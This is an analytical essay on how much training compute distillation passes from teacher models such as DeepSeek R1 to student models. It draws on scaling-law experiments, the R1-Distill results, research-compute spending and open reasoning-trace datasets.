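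DeepSeek made this dataset to fine-tune its own model on the way to the final R1, using reasoning examples generated by an intermediate version. The six distilled models reused those examples, so generating them took no extra compute, and all six students were in Busbridge and colleagues' best case. R1's last round of reinforcement learning came after the examples were generated, so it passed nothing on to the students.

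Epoch AI's essay describes this as distillation with the teacher's full probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples and do not mention using probabilities, so the count above treats it as training on text.

### The student's own pretraining

None of the R1-Distill models started from nothing. The student with 32 billion parameters began as Qwen2.5-32B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the pretraining dataset. If the model saw the whole dataset once, its pretraining took

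6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is nearly as much as the entire training of R1.

| Compute behind R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training of the teacher, R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining of the student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the kept examples | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Three training passes over them | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

The student embodies compute from both Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the three passes of distillation training took less than a thousandth as much as either company contributed. Pretraining the base model took about 1,400 times as much compute as those passes. The ratio is similar for every Qwen student, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute for both. It is slightly higher for the students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which started from Qwen2.5-Math. According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*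 (2025), Alibaba had pretrained those models further on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

The two sources may themselves have received compute from other models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data when training R1's base model, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages it was trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it may have learned from them. Alibaba's coding data also included synthetic text. The number of FLOP passed on this way is unknown, so the figure of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 counts only the compute DeepSeek used and may understate R1's adjusted compute.

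Leaving the student's pretraining out of C greatly inflates A/C. If C included only the teaching, about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a student that learned nothing from R1 would have an A/C of over 1,200, because it would still have everything it gained from Alibaba's pretraining. With the pretraining included, the same student correctly has an A/C of 1.

When C includes Alibaba's pretraining compute, Barnett's formula also gives an upper limit on the student's adjusted compute. If all of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP carried over, the adjusted compute would be about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the student's A/C about 2.2.

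### Adjusted compute depends on the test

To find a student's adjusted compute, an analyst plots the scores of models trained without teachers against their training compute and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the student's score. The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 20 points on one test and 4 points on another, and that a teacher raises its student's score by 8 points on both. The gain corresponds to about 2.5 times the compute on the first test and 100 times on the second.

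Something like this seems to have happened with R1's students. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved them several times the pretraining compute on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, which consists of competition problems. Epoch AI finds the size of this difference suspicious. R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student both score above 90 percent on MATH, so small differences in score can correspond to very large differences in compute.

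The larger estimate, an A/C of 100, is far above the ceiling of 2.2. It would mean that the student inherited about 86 times the FLOP that went into R1, although α cannot exceed 1. The two figures were probably measured in different ways. Long reasoning traces improve mathematics scores far more than additional pretraining does, so a comparison with ordinary pretrained models includes the benefit of a better method as well as the benefit of compute. Measured that way, R1's own adjusted compute is also far above 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate of α makes sense only if compute is measured the same way for both models.

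The teacher's own scores have the same problem. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 had large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Guo and colleagues report that V3 scored 39.2 percent and R1 79.8 percent on AIME, a contest for strong high school mathematicians. On a broad test of knowledge, V3 scored 88.5 and R1 90.8. On a test of following formatting instructions, V3 scored 86.1 and R1 83.3. Judged by AIME, the extra training was equivalent to a huge increase in pretraining compute. Judged by the knowledge test, it was equivalent to a much smaller increase, and judged by the instruction test, to a decrease.

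A fairer baseline for a distilled reasoning model would be the same base model trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with 512 attempts per training step. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens and the run lasted 10,400 steps, as R1-Zero's did, it would have taken about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at 10 FLOP per parameter per token. This is about three times the teaching compute but only a quarter of one percent of the base model's pretraining compute. If such a run were enough to match the distilled student, A/C would be barely above 1. The estimated saving from a teacher can therefore range from a hundredfold to almost none, depending on which training run distillation is assumed to replace.

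Using a broad set of tests makes the estimate less sensitive to any one of them. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation gives a severalfold saving in compute for students that keep about 95 percent of the teacher's performance across many domains. The guess rests partly on Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit, because distillation was only one part of Olmo's recipe. The other evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals and which users like almost as much. But Olmo's saving is in tokens and the mini models' saving is in parameters, and Epoch AI does not know how either converts into compute.

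### "Trained for a few hundred dollars"

A claim that somebody trained a strong reasoning model for a few hundred dollars can be accurate and still misleading. The smallest R1-Distill model has 1.5 billion parameters, and training it with three passes over the 4.3 billion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If chips run at a quarter of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour, that is about 130 chip-hours, or $260. The ranges that Denain and Wu use for speed and price give a cost of about $140 to $650.

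The $260 excludes the cost of writing the examples, which DeepSeek puts at $10,000, and the cost of pretraining the base model. That pretraining took nearly 1,500 times as much compute as the fine-tuning, and R1's own training took over 30,000 times as much. Without access to the two released models, nobody could repeat the result for close to $260. The claim does show that combining the compute embodied in two models costs little once other developers have paid to train them and released them.

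The $294,000 training cost that Guo and colleagues report for R1 covers only the reinforcement learning and the creation of the fine-tuning data. It excludes pretraining the base model, which accounts for most of R1's FLOP. It also excludes the trial experiments that DeepSeek ran on older chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters before the full-size run.

### Whether to count the experiments

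Every figure so far counts only final training runs and leaves out trial runs like those. A developer also uses compute to test ideas at small scale, train models it never releases and generate synthetic data. If a teacher makes some of that work unnecessary, the student's developer saves more compute than these figures include.

Denain and Wu estimated how large this hidden part is. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's released models into dollars and compared the total with its disclosed spending. They also included an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

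| Company | Spending on research compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These companies spent about $3 to $9 on everything else for every dollar they spent on final runs. The gap in FLOP is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

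Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have a higher share, because they can learn what works from the leaders and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its video models. Without them, its share falls to about 12 percent, though this is a low estimate because the total still includes research spending on video. Denain and Wu think estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, cannot settle whether the expectation holds.

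Including experiments can change A/C considerably. Suppose one developer uses 100 units of compute to reach some level from scratch, 10 of them in the final run. Another uses 25 units to reach the same level with a teacher's help, 5 of them in the final run. A/C is 2 if we count only the final runs and 4 if we count all the compute.

Some of the difference can come from sources other than the teacher's outputs. A developer can skip experiments because of a published paper, a rumor or the knowledge that something is possible, as Denain and Wu point out. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives R1's reward design and many of its training settings, which a reader could use without training on any traces.

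Compute used in final training runs is a better measure of what a student inherited than total research compute. A failed experiment affects the weights only through the choices it led to, and experiments differ so much between companies that including them would add more noise than information. Total compute matters more for export controls, because a company needs chips for its experiments as well as its final runs. Learning from a stronger model does not seem to remove that need. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, yet more than three quarters of MiniMax's research compute spending still went to work other than final runs.

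## When a teacher that already exists saves compute

We can only guess how much compute R1 saved its students. But at a much smaller scale, Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models of the same sizes with and without a teacher and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be.

### The experiments

The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web pages. The students trained only to match the teacher's probabilities, without the ordinary next-token loss, on pages the teacher had not trained on. Each model's score was its loss on text held back from training. A loss of 2.4 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 9 percent, and a loss of 2.2 means about 11 percent.

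In one set of runs, six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters each taught students of many sizes on several compute budgets. A second set kept the students the same and varied the teachers' size and the number of tokens they were trained on. A final set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and varied how long the students trained. The formula is based on 697 distillation runs, and 73 ordinary training runs provide the baseline.

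The runs with varied teachers showed that a teacher's size and its training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted each student's loss against its teacher's, the points fell on one smooth curve. A small teacher trained for a very long time and a larger one trained for less produced equally good students if the teachers had the same loss.

This supports Barnett's choice to use the teacher's adjusted compute in his formula instead of its actual compute. If a developer wastes half its compute on a badly balanced run, the student gets no benefit from the wasted half.

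### The scaling law

In simplified notation, the formula is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c) × G × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. Everything after the plus sign is the imitation gap, which is how far the student falls short of its teacher. The bracket on the right shrinks as the student gets more parameters (N_S) or more distillation tokens (D_S), just as loss does in ordinary training. A, B, c and the Greek letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to the runs.

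G depends on how the teacher compares with the student's own potential:

G = (1 + (L_T / (d × L_alone))^(1/f))^(−g × f)

L_alone is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and d, f and g are also fitted constants. With the published values, G is about 0.1 when the teacher's loss equals L_alone, so the student copies the teacher almost perfectly. G is about 0.8 when the teacher's loss is 20 percent below L_alone, and it approaches 1 for stronger teachers.

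The formula predicts, as any such law should, that a student with unlimited parameters and data matches its teacher's loss, and that students of a teacher that has learned nothing also learn nothing, however large they are. It fits the observed losses to within about 1 percent, including for students stronger than those used in the fit.

### Who pays for the teacher

For each of the four ways of counting the teacher's compute, the table compares distilling one student with training a model of the same size without distillation.

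| What the student's developer pays for, besides training the student | Typical situation | Which takes less compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Someone has published the teacher's outputs | Distillation, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size |
| Running the teacher | The developer downloads an open-weight teacher | Distillation up to such a level, but with a smaller saving |
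| Training the teacher | A lab trains a teacher and stores its outputs for many students | Ordinary training, if there is only one student |
| Training and running the teacher | A lab trains a teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |

An open-weight release gives other developers a teacher they didn't have to train, which moves them from the bottom half of the table to the top half. In their 2025 preprint, Busbridge and colleagues advise anyone who needs one student and has no teacher to train the student directly. The conference version is slightly softer, calling ordinary training "generally preferable" in that situation. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile for a lab that will use it to train many students or as a product. If training the teacher takes ten times the compute that each student saves, the lab needs more than ten students to save compute overall. If the lab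 releases the teacher's weights, students trained by other developers can count toward that total.

Distillation eventually stops helping, even when the teacher already exists. A model of a given size has a lowest possible loss, which it approaches as its training data grows. Distillation gets it there sooner but doesn't lower the limit. Based on the published constants for ordinary training, this limit is about 2.20 for 500 million parameters and about 1.78 for 10 billion. With enough compute, ordinary training catches up with distillation from the best possible teacher. It overtakes distillation from any other teacher, because the student keeps that teacher's flaws. People who download a teacher must choose from existing models, so ordinary training probably catches up earlier for them than the best-case curves suggest.

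Larger students keep benefiting from a teacher at larger budgets, because they take longer to approach their limit. They also need better teachers. Among students trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the one with 198 million parameters gained from every teacher in the experiment, while the one with 1.8 billion gained only from teachers trained with 10²¹ FLOP, the largest budget in that set.

Beyer and colleagues (2022) found that distillation for image recognition works best when training is very long. Busbridge and colleagues are not sure why their result differs, but they point out that the image models were trained on the same pictures many times and had far fewer possible answers.

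For a small student, running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. If the larger Olmo 3 teaches a student with 1 billion parameters, a given amount of compute covers about a twelfth as many tokens as it would in ordinary training. For a student with 10 billion parameters, it covers about half as many.

The best teacher in this case is a small model with very long training, because it reaches a given loss with fewer parameters. When Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best teacher, the number of training tokens reached the maximum their search allowed, 10¹⁷. That is far more text than anyone has, but the result still points toward longer training. Someone who downloads a small model trained on trillions of tokens gets a teacher that takes little compute to run, and another developer has already done the long training.

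Avoiding teacher compute entirely is harder with probabilities than with text. A full list of probabilities takes about 129 kilobytes per token in this study, so storing the lists for the whole web dataset of about 2 trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position would cut storage more than a hundredfold, but it raised the student's loss by 0.11. Mixing in 30 percent ordinary next-token training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the original.

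### A worked example

An appendix gives two examples of the saving. A student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with roughly three quarters of the compute that ordinary training would need, and a student with 10 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 with roughly half. These figures most likely apply to a teacher that already exists. The appendix presents them as covering the case where the developer also trains the teacher, but according to its previous paragraph, ordinary training always takes less compute in that case.

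The published constants for ordinary training make it possible to turn the second example into FLOP. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 19 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.2, which by the rule of six takes

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (19 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Distillation takes half of that, about 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the student's A/C is 2 relative to an ordinary model of the same size.

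But 10 billion parameters is far too many for 19 billion tokens. By the same constants, the cheapest ordinary model that reaches 2.2 has about 2.5 billion parameters and trains on about 45 billion tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The distilled student's A/C is only about 1.2 relative to that model, which also takes a quarter as much compute to run. Much of the apparent saving comes from comparing the student with an ordinary model that nobody would choose to train. Distillation makes more sense when the student has to be small, since a developer who wants a model that takes little compute to run cannot train a larger one instead.

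In slides for the 2025 conference, Busbridge and colleagues report recipes that are up to three times as efficient as the best ordinary training. A/C is therefore limited to about 3, however much compute went into the teacher. The estimate for R1's students on competition mathematics is far higher, at a hundredfold, but it comes from test scores and a different kind of training.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

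As the teacher improves, the student improves for a while and then gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. A better teacher sets a better example but is harder to copy. In every case Busbridge and colleagues measured, the student's probabilities diverged further from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

The scaling law shows how the two effects trade off. The fitted value of c is about 2.55, so when the teacher's loss falls by 10 percent, the factor L_T^(−c) grows by about 31 percent. Suppose a teacher's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, and the teacher is already strong enough that G stays close to 1. A capable student's gap to the teacher grows from 0.2 to 0.26, so its own loss improves from 2.20 to 2.06. A weak student's gap grows from 0.8 to 1.05, so its loss worsens from 2.80 to 2.85.

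A simplified mathematical model in the paper may explain why. The teacher and the student both build their answers from the same list of patterns, but the student can use only the first part of the list. The teacher has a limited total strength to spread over the patterns it uses, so when a more capable teacher adds patterns that the student cannot represent, it has less strength left for those the student could have learned. Busbridge and colleagues prove that in this model the student's error falls as the teacher becomes more capable, then stays level or rises once the teacher uses more patterns than the student can.

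They found the same effect in small networks trained on a puzzle in which some answers could be read directly from the input and others required a lookup. Widening the teacher helped the student up to a point and then hurt it. Training a teacher of fixed width on more data also eventually hurt the student, so the gap depends on how much the teacher has learned as well as on its size. In the language models, the students had the most trouble matching the teacher where it was most confident.

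Earlier researchers proposed that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when the teachers were trained with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

Because of the capacity gap, the strongest open model is not always the best teacher. If a developer releases a model with ten times the training compute of its last one, small students may gain little from the extra compute, or even do worse. An intermediate model can help by learning from the large model and then teaching the small one, according to earlier work that Busbridge and colleagues cite, but training it takes compute too.

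### Students that beat their teachers

Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers. These students were larger than their teachers and had a large enough training budget, and the teachers were fairly weak (up to 2.7 billion parameters). With still more distillation tokens, the students' loss rose until it matched their teachers'.

A larger student can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes, and with enough examples it learns to copy those mistakes. This explains why the student's lead disappears, but Busbridge and colleagues say it does not explain how the student got ahead. A student with limited data may get ahead because it learns the teacher's broad patterns before its quirks.

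The scaling law cannot reproduce these results exactly. Every term it adds to the teacher's loss is positive, so it always predicts a student at least slightly worse than its teacher. Since the law's prediction errors are around 1 percent, the students probably beat their teachers by small margins.

These students saved compute in that their developer outperformed the teacher without ordinary training on the data, but they had to be larger than the teacher and so took more compute to run. Developers who want to do much better than an open model would have to add something the teacher lacks, such as ordinary training on real text. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, but leave this for future work.

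### Synthetic pretraining text

The law covers one kind of distillation at a modest scale. Training the largest model in the study on the full 512 billion tokens would have taken only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. We can also learn little about reasoning from the loss. It tracked scores on simple English tests closely, but most of the models did little better than chance on school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on a teacher's written text, but they have not tested this.

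Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested something close to it. They took a published set of web pages rewritten as tutorials, tables, question lists and mathematical explanations, which other researchers had generated with SmolLM2, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained models on mixtures of original and rewritten pages. Their formula counts the compute for reading and rewriting each page:

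total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 4 × N_R × R × D

N is the size of the new model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, N_R is the size of the rewriter, and R is the share of the training tokens it rewrites. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter.

The best share of rewritten text rose with the budget, from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 percent at 10²² FLOP. Busbridge and colleagues found that teachers became less useful as compute grew, but they held the student's size fixed. Here the new model grows with the budget while the rewriter stays the same, so rewriting takes a shrinking share of the total compute, falling to less than 2 percent for the largest model, which has 22 billion parameters.

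That model took about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute and had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 collections of text, though SmolLM2's average was slightly better. SmolLM2's rewrites explain only part of the result, because a model trained at the same budget on original pages alone beat SmolLM2 on 6 of the 16. A tenth of the compute was enough partly because SmolLM2 is a small model trained on 11 trillion tokens, long past the point where extra tokens help much. The comparison shows that a rewriter's ability does not cap the new model's, but not that rewriting saved nine tenths of the compute.

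The rewrites helped most with mathematics and code. Training on rewrites alone instead of original pages alone cut the loss on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte and on code from 1.04 to 0.53. SmolLM2 had trained on mathematics and code collections that were better than anything in the web pages, and its rewrites probably passed on some of the benefit. The new model therefore gained partly from indirect access to good data, which a FLOP count does not measure.

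In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues started with only 5 billion tokens of text, trained a rewriter on them, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The only outside help was 1,000 documents that another model had rewritten, which taught the rewriter the format. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone. Rewriting therefore has benefits that don't come from a stronger teacher, and a developer who gains from an open model's rewrites may owe part of the gain to the variety of the text.

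Other laws for synthetic text treat generated tokens as a weaker substitute for real ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) counts each generated token as a fraction of a real one, between 0 and 1, that depends on model size and the amounts of both kinds of text. If the fraction were a half, 10 billion real tokens and 10 billion paraphrased ones would be worth 15 billion real ones. According to Roberts and colleagues, this work projects that paraphrases stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. They dispute this with their 22-billion-parameter model, which had an average loss of 0.983 with rewrites and 1.061 without. Their results on mathematics and code also suggest that a generated token can be worth more than a real one when the real text contains little of the subject.

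Roberts and colleagues also describe two 2025 studies that don't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models on web text mixed with a 7-billion-parameter model's rephrasings and got the best results with about 30 percent rephrased text. Qin and colleagues used only synthetic mathematics text and found that its benefits leveled off at about 300 billion tokens.

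There is also some evidence of a capacity gap in synthetic text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from synthetic data than models with 300 million, and that the gains eventually stopped growing as the generator became more capable. Roberts and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues (2025), working at a scale of trillions of tokens, found little benefit from rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters. A large open model may therefore pass on no more through rewriting than a small one, which takes far less compute to run.

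### Reasoning traces

There is less evidence on when reasoning traces are worth the extra compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students on each set of answers. Traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so the compute used to train on them could instead train a larger student on short answers. Traces were worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even in those cases, a mixture with 25 to 50 percent traces gave most of the gain in accuracy for much less compute.

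The experiment compares two ways of using the same teacher, so it doesn't measure how much compute the teacher saved. It does suggest that the most informative form of distillation is a poor use of compute for small students, which fits the finding that small students have trouble copying strong teachers.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found something similar when it paired teachers and students of different sizes. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion, and DeepSeek-R1 was a poor match for a student with 3 billion. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was too weak to teach a student with 14 billion. Traces from a model family unlike the student's often gave worse results too, perhaps because the style of reasoning was unfamiliar to the student. Neither a teacher's size nor its reasoning scores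 reliably predicted how well its traces would teach a student, whereas a teacher's loss was enough to predict how well it would teach a given student in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments.

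## Evidence from small models trained on reasoning traces

The main evidence on how much training compute reasoning traces pass on comes from DeepSeek's R1-Distill models and the open projects that copied the method. Their developers wanted to build strong models, not measure compute. They mostly report test scores and only occasionally compare them with those of a similar model trained without a teacher.

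### DeepSeek's six students

Four of the R1-Distill students started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek did no RL on the students, although *DeepSeek-R1* notes that RL could have improved them substantially.

The students learned only from text. DeepSeek describes only fine-tuning on written examples, and Hugging Face agrees, although Epoch AI's essay describes the students as learning from R1's full probabilities. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models also divide text into tokens differently, so R1's probabilities would not have lined up with the students' vocabularies. About 178,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples cover general requests such as writing and translation, and for these DeepSeek reused part of the fine-tuning data from its earlier V3 model.

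The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, as DeepSeek measured it.

| Model | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
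| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), no long reasoning | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a far larger model, but did much worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Among the Qwen students, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH and 28 points lower on GPQA.

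DeepSeek's results table compares the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with the models they started from. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from a project that builds open datasets of reasoning traces, compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The distilled model scored 51.3 percent on AIME 2024 against 15.0 for the chat model, 88.0 against 70.8 on MATH, and 33.2 against 24.6 on GPQA. Some of the mathematics gain may not come from distillation, because DeepSeek's student started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics.

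Guha and colleagues scored this student 16 points lower on GPQA than DeepSeek, which reported 49.1. That gap is nearly twice the 8.6 points that Guha and colleagues found the model gained from distillation. They scored it at 24.6 before distillation, about what guessing gives on four-option questions. Any estimate of the compute a teacher saved on GPQA therefore depends heavily on which team ran the test.

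DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, directly with RL for over 10,000 steps without a teacher. The RL model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, 91.6 on MATH and 55.0 on GPQA, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model of the same size. The distilled student scored 72.6, 94.3 and 62.1. By the estimate given earlier, the RL run took about three times as much compute as writing the kept examples and training the student on them, yet the RL model scored 25 points lower on AIME. Using the teacher therefore cut the compute for this stage of training by more than a factor of three. The exact factor is unknown because DeepSeek did not continue the RL run to see when the model would match the student.

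Small models may never match distilled ones through RL alone. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. In another test, Qwen2-Math-7B improved after about 10,000 steps of RL, reaching 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for a chat version of the same model. That is still far below the 55.5 percent scored by the distilled 7-billion-parameter student. Without a teacher, developers might have to use a larger model.

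### Why mathematics shows such large savings

Epoch AI estimates that R1 saved its student models compute by a factor of several on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. These estimates include whatever the students gain from reasoning at length, which differs enormously between tests.

In a side experiment, Guha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, an Nvidia model whose long reasoning can be switched on or off with an instruction. Turning reasoning on raised its score from 48.8 to 89.0 percent on MATH, from 2.0 to 45.3 percent on AIME 2025, and from 34.7 to 55.9 percent on GPQA. The weights, and so the training compute, were the same in both cases. Estimating the model's pretraining compute from a curve of scores against compute would give a vastly higher figure with reasoning on, and the gap between the two estimates would be much larger for MATH than for GPQA.

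A model does well on competition problems by working through many steps and checking them. GPQA also requires facts from physics, chemistry and biology, which a student has to get from its pretraining or from whatever the traces happen to mention. So the GPQA figure is probably the closer estimate of the compute R1 passed on, and the MATH figure mostly reflects a method that R1's developers found and that a student can learn from text.

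DeepSeek used a small part of R1's total compute to find that method. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 hours of H800 chip time for R1-Zero, the first RL model, and 41,000 for R1's own training. Even at the chips' top speed, that comes to 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1. If the traces mainly passed on what R1 had learned in RL, this smaller figure is the relevant one. But RL barely worked on DeepSeek's small models, so R1 probably needed its large base model to learn the method.

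### Open datasets of traces

After R1's release, other groups built their own sets of traces, and many published them. The largest efforts came from Guha and colleagues and from Nvidia. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's work. A newer project, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. It used GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, as the teacher. Each trace records a whole attempt at a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository.

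| Project | Teacher | Traces | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues, early version | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 25.3% on AIME 2025 |
| Guha and colleagues, final version | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.3% on AIME 2025 |
| Moshkov and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 3.2 million | Qwen2.5 base models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | More accurate on contest mathematics than any open model of similar size except QwQ-32B |
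| Raoof and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Qwen3-32B | Average over seven agent tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8% |

Without training on reasoning traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 8.0 percent on AIME 2025. Guha and colleagues' final model scored an average of 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size across 12 tests.

*OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports more than 1,000 experiments, most of which trained the same Qwen model on 31,600 traces and varied one part of the recipe at a time. The trained models' scores differed by 17 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Asking the teacher for up to 16 answers to the same question enlarged the dataset without lowering its quality. Models trained on QwQ-32B's traces scored about 2 to 3 points higher than those trained on R1's, although R1 itself scores 8 points higher than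 QwQ-32B on GPQA and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance exams.

Raoof and colleagues found something similar with agents. They had five models attempt the same 10,000 tasks, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on each set of traces. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed OpenAI model, scored highest of the five on these tests but was the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the student of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, but Raoof and colleagues did not test this.

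As in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, then, a stronger teacher's extra compute does not always reach the student.

For the largest of these datasets, Moshkov and colleagues collected 540,000 mathematics problems from an online forum and had the two teachers write 5.2 million solutions, of which 3.2 million passed their checks. R1 wrote 4.2 million of the 5.2 million, with a limit of 16,384 tokens each. This would have taken at most 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or just over 0.1% of R1's training compute.

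They also wanted solutions in which the model runs Python code partway through its reasoning. Neither R1 nor QwQ-32B would write these when asked, so they used LIMO, a Qwen model that another group had fine-tuned on only about a thousand reasoning examples and that still followed instructions well. LIMO wrote 1.2 million solutions, of which 15,000 passed the filters. QwQ-32B, fine-tuned on those, wrote 700,000 more. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on QwQ-32B's output then produced the final set, which came to 1.7 million solutions after filtering. The finished models had learned from R1, QwQ and LIMO, which was itself built on another Qwen model, and nobody could say how many FLOP each release contributed.

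At the other extreme, *s1* (2025), from a group at Stanford and the University of Washington, used only 1,000 questions. The traces came from Google's Gemini, a closed model, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning took about seven GPU-hours, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and the group reports that the model was competitive with OpenAI's o1-preview. For the next version, s1.1, the group used the same method with traces from R1, an open-weight model, and trained Qwen models of several sizes, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes.

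### Distillation and RL compared in compute

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades text that the student writes. This gives the cleanest comparison with RL, where the student also learns from its own attempts. Alibaba used the method to train small Qwen3 models with a larger one as the teacher. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's technical report found that this took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours of RL and gave better results. Hugging Face also reports that Thinking Machines Lab used the method to match an RL baseline with a fraction of the compute.

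Even a developer who downloads the teacher may save only a small part of the total compute. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B took about 0.25% as much compute as pretraining the model, so a tenfold saving on that run would leave A/C very close to 1.

The result changes if developers use much more RL. If a developer's RL takes as much compute as its pretraining, a teacher that cuts the RL compute to a tenth would reduce the total by 45 percent, for an A/C of about 1.8. On-policy distillation can save more as a field moves more of its compute from pretraining to RL.

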